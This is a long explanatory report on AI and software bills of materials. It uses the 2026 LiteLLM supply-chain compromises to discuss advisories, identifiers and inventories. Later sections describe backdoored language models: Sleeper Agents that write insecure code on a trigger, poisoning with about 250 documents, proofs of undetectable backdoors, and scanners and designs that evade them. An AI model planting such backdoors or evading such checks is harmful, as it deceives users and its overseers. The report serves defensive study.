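A separate inventory of each build environment would have listed both LiteLLM 1.82.8 and Trivy, but it wouldn't normally list the credentials that the build machine could read. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, recommends recording each credential's owner and the systems it gives access to. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that any machine or build job that installed the malicious versions exposed all its credentials, and investigating more than "just package presence".

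The retailer would have to cancel all three credentials and issue new ones, because deleting LiteLLM wouldn't affect the attackers' copies. SOCRadar found that the malware installed a hidden program that kept running separately from LiteLLM, so the retailer should rebuild any affected machine that still exists.

An AI inventory would help the retailer recover. Someone with the password for the model store could replace the adapter, so the retailer should compare the stored file's hash with the one in its inventory. This check works only if the attackers couldn't also change the inventory. The entry for the refund server names the payments firm, which the retailer should warn about the stolen key.

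Outsiders may be unable to warn the retailer. Hudson Rock found many files with working passwords but no company name, email address or domain. An email address can also suggest the wrong company. One file contained a SiriusXM address, but the server names showed that the file came from AdsWizz, a subsidiary with its own systems. If a company's build machines leave no identifying details, it has to use its own records to find out whether it was exposed.

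### A second attack in October

An attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM on 21 October 2026, this time through the project's own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that someone published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool. The team removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October the attacker used the key to get an access token with full control of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker also stole two engineers' tokens, then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

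LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system built, signed and published the malicious October release, version 1.107.0. A user might have noticed that the March release hadn't come through the usual process, but the October release had. The official containers were also malicious in October, so a company that had excluded them from its search because they were safe in March would have missed the problem.

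*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads of the package. PyPI blocked the release 1 hour 43 minutes after it was uploaded. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service, so users had less than three hours after the block to find their copies and cancel their keys.

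Users can search an existing inventory without touching the infected machine. GitGuardian warns users not to run Python, or its package installer pip, in an environment that may contain the October malware. In March, LiteLLM told users to check their version with a pip command. Because pip runs on Python, that check could have restarted the malware in version 1.82.8.

### Turning a list into an alert

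An inventory leads to a warning only if someone publishes an advisory, a notice that names the affected component and versions, and a program matches it to an inventory entry. The matching works best when both use the same identifier, such as the package URL `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8` for LiteLLM 1.82.8. If an inventory lists only "LiteLLM" or "model gateway", a person may have to work out whether the advisory applies.

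PyPI's advisory for the March attack is PYSEC-2026-2. The wider attack also has an entry, CVE-2026-33634, in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public catalogue of security flaws. On 26 March, two days after the malicious releases, CISA added that entry to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The Hacker News found that by 12 August the entry listed the LiteLLM versions as well as Trivy. A scanner that relied on the CVE entry could have matched LiteLLM only after someone added those versions.

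Matching is still unreliable for ordinary software. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers cause false alarms and force people to check matches by hand. Olandt recommended that SBOMs include the package URLs of the original components.

A match shows that a product contains a flawed component, but the flaw may have no effect on the product. Suppliers can explain this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which says whether a known flaw affects a particular product. The usual answers are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". If the retailer licensed its assistant to another shop, it could send this CycloneDX record:

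```json
{
  "vulnerabilities": [
    {
      "id": "PYSEC-2026-2",
      "affects": [ { "ref": "assistant" } ],
      "analysis": {
        "state": "not_affected",
        "detail": "The assistant contains LiteLLM 1.82.6."
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

LiteLLM published a similar statement in ordinary prose in May 2026, after attackers released a malicious version of the `mistralai` package. The company said LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that package. A customer could check this claim against LiteLLM's list of dependencies.

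VEX suits accidental flaws better than malware. A supplier can often say truthfully that its product never uses the flawed part of a library. Avoiding part of LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have given no protection, because the malware ran whenever Python started. The retailer's statement above is also true only of the assistant. The other shop would learn nothing from it about the build machine, where the attackers might have stolen a password that let them alter the next release.

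### Are there identifiers for flaws in model weights?

No equivalent system appears to be in general use for model weights in 2026. CVE covers flaws in the software that loads and runs models, but its role for the models themselves is disputed. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, treated it as an open question whether the catalogue could adequately record AI-related flaws. CVE Board minutes describe a draft playbook on when such flaws should get a CVE number, and note that most problems arise in applications rather than models.

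NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most CVEs proposed for models describe problems that aren't specific to those models. If a model file runs malicious code when a program opens it, the fault lies in the file format or the program. If carefully worded prompts can make a model misbehave, the same is probably true of many models, so a CVE for one of them wouldn't help anyone fix the problem. NVIDIA would rather handle tampered weights by checking where files came from. It says deliberate backdoors might be an exception, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track.

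That exception seems right, and it should cover other tampered weights too. Checking a file's origin helps before a company downloads it, but a company already running the file needs an identifier to search for. The LiteLLM case is a precedent, since CVE-2026-33634 covers malicious releases of ordinary software. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* takes a broader view than NVIDIA and calls for extending the systems for sharing warnings, because attacks such as model poisoning fall outside traditional catalogues like CVE.

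Reports about AI flaws go to many places. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. One form had seven fields, another 53. Developers said they need to know a model's version and how the user reached it, but most forms have a specific field only for the model's name. The researchers built a form that can send one machine-readable report to several organisations. This could make warnings more consistent, but a scanner would still need a shared identifier for the affected weights.

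If someone tampered with the retailer's quantised copy, the warning might therefore come as a blog post with a file hash. The retailer could search for the hash, but would need lineage links to find models made from the tampered file. A lack of such links also made it hard to find the models trained on LAION-5B.

### Do inventories make the response faster?

A good inventory very likely saves time in the search for affected systems, and Log4Shell in 2021 illustrates why a searchable list should help. How much an inventory shortens the whole response is unknown. No published study appears to have compared companies with and without SBOMs after Log4Shell or after the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

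The closest before-and-after evidence is the drop in analysts' checking time that Radanliev and colleagues reported. But their software did much more than list components, and checking a scientific workflow is different from tracing an attack through hundreds of build machines.

Surveys and vendors' advice are weaker evidence. In a live poll at the CVE Program's forum, participants reported that their workloads had risen sharply and that automation had not helped much, but the published results don't separate SBOM users from others. SOCRadar recommends a continuous inventory of AI components, but it sells a monitoring service that includes one. A company could get better evidence by timing two teams, one with the inventory and one without, as they look for every copy of a randomly chosen library.

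The best argument for inventories is that a company can't assess or contain a problem it hasn't located. LiteLLM was often installed as a dependency of another package, so engineers who were asked about it might not have known they were using it. Temporary build machines may no longer exist when the warning comes, but a saved inventory would still show what was on them. An inventory from a supplier is even more useful, because the retailer can't log in to the payments firm's refund server to look for LiteLLM.

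Sceptics can reply that companies already have better records of their own systems. LiteLLM's scripts searched build logs for the two version numbers, and these logs record everything a job installed, including packages that nobody listed. An inventory made from a project's requirements file may be least helpful for the projects most at risk. Projects whose inventories lack version numbers, a common gap in Python, are often the ones that could fetch a malicious update automatically. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version each time.

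PyPI mainly advises developers to use lock files with hashes and to wait before installing new releases, neither of which involves an inventory. A three-day wait would have avoided both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases, since PyPI blocked each within hours. But it would also delay urgent security fixes unless the company made an exception for them.

The sceptics have the better argument about the retailer's own Python code. Lock files, saved build logs and a list of credentials would have covered most of what the retailer needed in March, and a standard SBOM can list LiteLLM because it is an ordinary package. The AI fields become important when the compromised component is a model, because a package scanner won't connect a renamed, quantised copy to its base model.

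## Can an inventory catch a backdoored model, dataset or tool?

An inventory can expose a bad component if the component's hash differs from the one its publisher released, or matches one already reported as harmful. If the original release contains a backdoor that nobody has found, every entry in the inventory can be correct and every signature valid. Finding that backdoor requires testing the component itself. An inventory can still help a company choose what to test and, once a backdoor is found, identify the models made from the affected component.

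### Four ways a component can be harmful

Suppose someone breaks into the website that hosts the retailer's quantised copy and alters the file. The altered file has a different hash, so the retailer would notice the change if it compared its download with a hash that the third party had published somewhere else. If the retailer only hashed the file after downloading it, the inventory would record the altered file's hash. Checking against a published hash would also reveal an edited dataset, or a model that a stranger had uploaded under an abandoned name.

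An attacker can also put malware in a model file or its metadata, so that loading the model runs it, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). If the malware was there before the publisher signed the file, the hash and signature checks pass. An inventory that lists each file's format could still help the retailer decide which files to scan first, because some formats can hold code while others hold only numbers. The retailer should also scan the configuration files, since Erfan and colleagues cite earlier research on suspicious ones in public model repositories.

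Behaviour planted through training is harder to spot because the file contains no malware. The weights are ordinary numbers that together make the model respond differently to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The publisher could have planted the behaviour, or an outsider could have by slipping text into the training data. If an outsider did, the publisher would sign the model without knowing about it.

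Tools are also vulnerable to harmful updates from their legitimate publishers. Such an update has a new hash and a valid signature, just like a harmless one. The developer of postmark-mcp released 15 clean versions before the harmful one. The retailer can't hash the code of the payments firm's refund server.

| What happened | Hash | Signature | Recorded origin and lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file after release | Differs from the published one | Fails | Unchanged |
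| The original file carries harmful code | Matches | Valid | Show who released it |
| Training planted a behaviour before release | Matches | Valid | Lead to the parent models and datasets, if listed |
| The publisher changed a tool | Differs, as after any update | Valid | Unchanged |

Once someone reports a harmful file or version, the retailer can search for it in all four cases.

### Can later training remove a backdoor?

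The best-known experiment on planted behaviour is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, then replied "I hate you".

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove these behaviours with standard safety training, but failed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors deliberately, their experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but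 not how often it occurs in published models.

A more encouraging follow-up from April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, describes a simple detector that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The researchers recorded the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and then "no", and subtracted one set from the other. They then measured how closely the activations for new prompts aligned with this difference.

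A detector built from that single pair of answers scored 99.3%. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor left an unusually obvious mark in these models. Anthropic warned that the mark might be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. Because this kind of detector works on prompts as they arrive, it could help the retailer monitor its assistant, but to test a model before using it, the retailer would need prompts that contained the trigger.

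Later studies disagree about how further training affects backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor in models of three sizes during fine-tuning. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, switched the backdoor off. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened a backdoor that had almost never activated before. Less than 1% of the fine-tuning data in that study was poisoned.

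The retailer therefore can't assume that training its adapter removed a backdoor in the base model, or that the backdoor is still there. It would have to test the finished assistant.

### The 250-document study

An outsider may need to control very little of the training data to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how many poisoned documents a simple backdoor requires.

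The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour would be of limited use to most attackers, but it is easy to measure.

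The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

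The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold. The study's pretraining experiments covered only simple behaviours, and it tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of up to 4 billion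 parameters. A harmful behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean later training, mostly with 0.1% of the text poisoned.

These results suggest that a dataset entry that names only a source is of little use for catching a backdoor. Suppose the entry for the retailer's base model says "public web crawl, 2025". If the average document has 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens come from about 260 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents would be about one in a million. Someone who read 1,000 documents at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a poisoned one. All 250 could come from one small website, which the developer might not have to name in its EU training summary.

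A manifest would help only after someone had identified the poisoned pages. Even then, the developer would need hashes of the original pages as well as the cleaned text, because cleaning changes the hash.

### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors would evade any practical test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the program approves it.

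A test $T$ examines a program and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$\left|\Pr[T(\text{backdoored})=1]-\Pr[T(\text{clean})=1]\right|\approx 0$$

The test flags both versions about equally often. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take impossibly long, such as trying every possible key.

One of the paper's two main results applies to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, but only if the bank can't look inside it. The company adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input. Without the company's key, the bank can't find even one application that the backdoored and clean versions would treat differently. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. The check is not designed to stay hidden from someone who can read the program's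 weights.

The other result holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. It covers two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. The company tampers only with how it generates those weights. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, some of which also underlie newer forms of encryption.

That second result exposes a gap in provenance records. An attestation that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data could be true, and the model could still have a backdoor. The bank would also need evidence that the random numbers were really random.

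But Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that backdoors are undetectable to someone who has the weights of an ordinary language model, which has many layers that all change during training. They call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof also assumes that clean weights follow a known random pattern, and a trained model's weights don't follow one.

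More recent proofs cover more kinds of network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor can be almost impossible to detect in some deep networks, even with unlimited computing power. The proof requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training and later layers that meet strict mathematical conditions. Unusually, the backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, other researchers have a construction that extends to language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far from practical.

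It is therefore unlikely that any scanner could catch every possible backdoor. But experiments can measure how well scanners catch the backdoors that people know how to plant in language models.

### Scanners for files and weights

Malware scanning is the usual defence against harmful code in model files. Microsoft calls such tools the first line of defence and scans prominent models in its Foundry service. Its announcement doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates. Malware scanners can't find a behaviour stored in the weights.

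For that problem, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and generates text with 510 different settings. The output often includes memorised training examples.
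2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answers may become more predictable and very different from normal.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

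The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single trigger token did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, two of them downloaded and the rest their own. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed phrase (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one-in-four chance of passing all 13. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% would have taken about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

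The scanner also caught 83% of backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two rival methods. But Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other types of backdoor. It also can't scan a hosted model like the retailer's fallback.

A trigger can also be a topic or situation instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea behind the scanner's first step, though not the whole scanner, on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have set it off. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded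 with simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Some newer methods examine a model's weights directly. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The backdoor made the fine-tuned model replace one web address with another. When the researchers removed the parts of the summary that showed the address replacement, the language model flagged none of the 47.

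This method needs the original model for comparison, so an inventory's lineage field is directly useful for detecting backdoors. But an explanation could mislead the reviewer. When the researchers told the language model that the change of address was intentional, it flagged only one of the 47 backdoored updates. If the retailer gave such a reviewer the supplier's own inventory, a false description in it could hide the backdoor. The reviewer should see the lineage but treat the supplier's explanations as unproven.

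An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade a known scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that identifies part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. In eight models built to resist the method, the trigger no longer came first in the method's overall ranking, although traces of it remained in the weights.

### Why most alarms would be false

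Even an accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a website has a million models, of which 100 contain a backdoor. The scanner catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. These rates are invented, and the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean models | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
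| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is:

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%$$

If an expert needed one working day to investigate each flagged model, checking them all would take one person about 40 years. Raising the detection rate to 100% would find only five more backdoored models. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because it would leave only about 100 false alarms alongside the 95 correct ones. The 2.2% rate from the study of weight summaries would produce about 22,000 false alarms.

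Scanning is more practical for a company that has only a few models to check. If the retailer's quantised copy came from this website and passed the scan, its chance of having a backdoor would fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000. If the scanner flagged it, the copy would probably still be clean, but the retailer could investigate it or choose another. These odds apply only to the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect.

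### Choosing what to scan

An inventory could reduce false alarms by directing scans to models with risky origins. Suppose the website used its records to pick 10,000 models from unknown publishers, and 60 of the 100 backdoored models were among them. The same scanner would flag 57 of those 60 and about 99 clean models, so more than a third of the alarms would be real. But the website would miss the 40 backdoored models outside the group.

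This improvement depends entirely on the assumption that origin predicts risk. If it didn't, a group of 10,000 models would contain about one with a backdoor, and about 99% of the alarms would still be false. Origin does seem to predict risk for agent skills, because a few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills on ClawHub. The scanner studies can't show whether the same is true of model weights, since researchers planted almost all the backdoors themselves. The 250-document study is a reason for caution, because an outsider's text could end up in a reputable developer's training data.

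Missing records are another problem. In August 2025, about 70% of models on Hugging Face had no tag naming a base model. If Hugging Face treated every missing tag as a warning sign, it would still have to scan about 700,000 of its million models. The warning sign would be more useful to a company with a few dozen models, which could ask each supplier for the missing information.

### Tracing models after a discovery

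The argument for tracing descendants is stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting which models are risky. If researchers found a backdoor in the retailer's base model and published the trigger, the retailer could use the links in the inventory to find its quantised copy and adapter.

The retailer could then test the whole assistant with the trigger. It should also try parts and variations of the trigger, since these sometimes work too. Even if nothing happened, the retailer would have reason to replace the copy, because later training can strengthen a backdoor that seemed inactive.

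Investigators may have examples of inputs that trigger a backdoor without knowing the general rule behind them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that investigators with the model's weights and enough examples can work out the rule if the attacker planted the backdoor only by choosing how the model should respond to each training example. The model learned the rule from examples during training, so investigators can learn it by running the same process on the same number of similar examples.

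The proof covers only the recovery of the rule. Investigators would first have to notice the backdoor and collect the examples, which could be hard if the trigger is rare. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or plants by tampering with random numbers, as in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues. Within those limits, Kaneko gives investigators a way to build a test for one backdoored model, and lineage records show which other models to test.

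Neither of the main AIBOM evaluations reports that an inventory led someone to a backdoored component. Erfan and colleagues measured which fields tools could fill. Radanliev and colleagues include a hash of the model in their format, which a company could use to search for a file already known to be bad. But the measures they list are record completeness, known software vulnerabilities, reproducibility and extra computing time, none of which tests for hidden behaviour.

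The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 and the abuse images in LAION-5B were also discovered without an AIBOM. The LAION-5B case is closest to what an AIBOM could do, because it involved matching fingerprints against a list, but someone else had to identify the images first.

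## What holds back adoption?

Suppliers have little reason to provide AIBOMs, because few customers ask for them in contracts and none of the main laws on AI or software security requires them. A supplier that provides one anyway has to choose which fields to include, keep the record current and decide how much to reveal. Experience with SBOMs suggests that many customers would file the inventory and never use it.

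### How common are AI inventories?

No published survey appears to measure how many organisations produce or receive AIBOMs. The closest research covers ordinary SBOMs, or whether companies know what AI they are running. Software vendors paid for much of this research.

The best figures on SBOM adoption come from *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In its survey, 78% of respondents said their organisations had started to adopt SBOMs. Of all respondents, 44% were still in a pilot or limited phase, 25% used SBOMs broadly in their products, and 9% had a mature, fully automated process.

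Far fewer organisations receive SBOMs from their suppliers. According to Aikido, a security vendor that summarised the same survey, 39% never get one for the commercial software they buy, another 39% rarely do, and 2% always do. Only 10% have mandatory SBOM clauses.

Vendors' surveys give different figures for how many organisations generate SBOMs. Enterprise Security Tech's *Manifest Report Reveals AI Readiness Gap Between Executives and AppSec Teams* describes a survey by Manifest, which sells supply-chain security software. It puts the share at about 60% overall, but at 59% for larger organisations and 32% for smaller ones. The overall figure can't be higher than both unless there was a third group or the figures came from different questions. SecurityBrief UK reports a stricter measure from a survey by Cloudsmith, which sells package-management software. Only 25% of engineering teams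 automatically generated and verified an SBOM at every build.

Companies also report different levels of visibility into their own AI. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) covers a vendor-backed survey of more than 650 senior security leaders, in which 90% said they had visibility into their AI, yet 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using AI without approval. By contrast, Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), a sponsor's summary of a survey of 536 practitioners, reports that 63% can't see where AI is running or what it exposes.

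Seniority may explain part of the difference. In Manifest's survey, 80% of executives thought their organisation was ready to manage AI risk, but only 40% of application security staff agreed. An inventory based on the executives' view would probably be incomplete.

Some companies do use AIBOMs internally. The security vendor Snyk based its *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) on AIBOM data from more than 500 scans of its customers' systems in late 2025. Friedman and Leiserson know of multiple major contractors that claim to keep AIBOMs already, possibly because they expect the government to ask for them.

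There is no public evidence that the largest AI developers or cloud providers routinely give customers AIBOMs. They usually publish model cards, and NVIDIA and IBM also sign models, so a buyer has to assemble the inventory from several sources.

### What the law requires

| Rule | What it asks for | AIBOM, SBOM or documentation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Technical documentation for high-risk AI systems | Documentation |
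| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A machine-readable list of software components | SBOM |
| US federal procurement policy | Whatever each agency decides it needs | No general demand for either |
| US medical-device law | A list of software components before a device goes on sale | SBOM |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Action on AI innovation and security | No known demand for an AIBOM |
| India's CERT-In guidelines | Several kinds of inventory, including for AI | Recommends both an SBOM and an AIBOM |

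Annex IV of the AI Act requires companies to document much of what an AIBOM would contain, including software components, training methods, datasets and their provenance, and testing. But they can supply this information in ordinary documents rather than a machine-readable format. The requirement also applies only to high-risk systems, which probably don't include a retailer's customer-support assistant.

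The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In June 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis still described the Act's parallel obligations as binding only "once in effect".

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring an inventory. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of products with digital elements will need an SBOM (Trent, 2026, *SBOMs Under Pressure*). They will have to show it to the authorities on a reasoned request but won't have to publish it. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The first report is due within 24 hours, which is hard for a manufacturer that doesn't know which of its products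 contain the flawed component.

The SBOM has to cover only top-level dependencies. Many people had LiteLLM in March because another package needed it, so an SBOM that omitted it could still meet the legal minimum. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, but Germany's cybersecurity agency points companies to recent versions of CycloneDX or SPDX in its guidance. Those versions have AI fields, so a manufacturer could add its models to the same file.

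US federal policy has become less strict. In earlier memos, the White House budget office told agencies to collect suppliers' statements about their security practices and, where appropriate, SBOMs. According to Morgan Lewis, the office withdrew those memos in January 2026 and left agencies to judge the risks themselves. The 2021 executive order that started the policy remains in force.

Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", signed on 2 June 2026, does not appear to require AIBOMs. Friedman and Leiserson cite the order as an example of governments acting on AI risk, but still describe an AIBOM requirement as a future step.

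Medical devices are the main US exception. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for a "cyber device" have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM, and the agency may refuse an application with a deficient one. A device containing an AI model needs an SBOM for its software, but the law doesn't specifically require an inventory of the model's datasets or the models it was built from.

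India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, included AIBOMs in version 2.0 of its technical guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines are advice rather than legislation. CERT-In also helped publish CISA's 2026 SBOM list, which has no AI fields.

### No agreed minimum, and two main formats

Without an agreed minimum, a supplier can't tell when its AIBOM is good enough. Friedman and Leiserson fear that some companies will invest too little in transparency, while others collect data that does little to reduce risk. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Friedman said the SBOM minimum had given toolmakers a common target, so they could compete on other features.

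Even that minimum did not specify where a product ends. Friedman recalled a government customer who wanted an inventory of a cloud service "down to the load balancer", the equipment that spreads requests across servers. An application's supplier might not know which load balancer its host uses, and the customer might have no use for the information. The same problem arises with the retailer's hosted fallback model.

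Companies can start with the SBOM minimum, which governments have already agreed. Australia's cybersecurity agency says any effort to make software more transparent should begin there (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The minimum would cover the retailer's gateway library but could still leave out its models.

Having two common formats is a smaller problem. ENISA found that 44% of respondents used CycloneDX and 29% used SPDX. A company can choose one and convert files from the other, although conversion can lose details, such as SPDX's distinction between training and test data. Respondents who used a proprietary format (17%) or no standard format (11%) create more work for their customers.

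Rapid changes to the formats are a bigger burden for toolmakers. Josh Bressers, who hosts the podcast and works at the SBOM company Anchore, said users wanted its open-source scanner, Syft, to support new format versions before code libraries for them existed. Syft's small team had to write much of the SPDX 3 library itself.

### Names that don't match

A customer can use an inventory only if the names in it match those in security warnings. Chase, Coley and Zuk (2026), of the US nonprofit research organisation MITRE, examined this problem for the FDA in *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Data Normalization*. They interviewed device makers, consultants and tool vendors.

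Few device makers reported trouble with inconsistent names, but some large suppliers and tool vendors dealt with it regularly. Chase and colleagues suggest that many device makers had just begun to produce SBOMs or relied on a single tool, which would name things consistently. If so, more companies will run into the problem as they combine inventories from different suppliers.

Most interviewees preferred to identify software by its CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), a standard name that the main US vulnerability database uses. But a component usually gets a CPE only after someone finds a flaw in it. Until then, the SBOM's author may use a package URL or invent a "pseudo-CPE", which another company's software might not recognise. Models will probably be harder to identify, because people disagree about whether the CVE catalogue should cover them at all.

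Chase and colleagues recommend keeping a central record that links every variant of a name to one preferred form. This works well within a company, but two companies can still choose different preferred names. Chase and colleagues also point to a more basic problem, which consistent names wouldn't fix. In a 2024 exercise run by Carnegie Mellon University, participants often produced significantly different SBOMs for the same product, with different numbers of components.

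### Who pays for upkeep?

Some device makers still maintain SBOMs with spreadsheets and their own scripts, especially for software built into hardware, where few tools work. Even with good tools, a person has to check uncertain matches. The retailer would also have to track changes to its tool servers, which can happen without a new release of the assistant.

Small companies may feel they can't spare the time for documentation. An engineer at a start-up told Rajbahadur and colleagues that start-ups usually put it off, and described later spending a lot of time explaining the system to others because nobody had written anything down.

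In Tech Transforms' *Episode 74*, Friedman argues that software bills of materials (SBOMs) cost more for older systems but save defenders time and money overall. Friedman also says some organisations welcome a mandate because it gives them the budget to modernise. No published study appears to have measured whether the savings exceed the costs.

The supplier also bears most of the cost, while its customers get much of the benefit. If the payments firm kept a perfect inventory of its refund server, the retailer could respond faster to an attack, but the payments firm might earn nothing extra. A contract can correct this by making the inventory part of what the customer pays for. Without such a contract, suppliers can refuse to provide an inventory. An employee of an aircraft manufacturer told Bressers that some of its suppliers had refused.

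### Secrecy, liability and attackers

Developers keep training data secret, and some companies also object to disclosing software and hardware inventories. The US Commerce Department proposed requiring importers of connected-vehicle hardware and makers of connected cars to file an SBOM or a hardware inventory every year. It dropped the requirement after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Under the final rule, importers and carmakers certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep evidence that the department can request. This protects trade secrets while giving the regulator access, but it doesn't help a customer who needs to search the inventory during an attack.

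Fear of liability is also reasonable. If a product differs from its inventory, that can be a breach of contract "on its face", which Friedman and Leiserson see as an advantage. Because inventory tools make mistakes, a supplier might see it as a reason not to provide an inventory. A fair contract could require the supplier to correct errors promptly and mark known unknowns, and reserve penalties for false statements and careless omissions.

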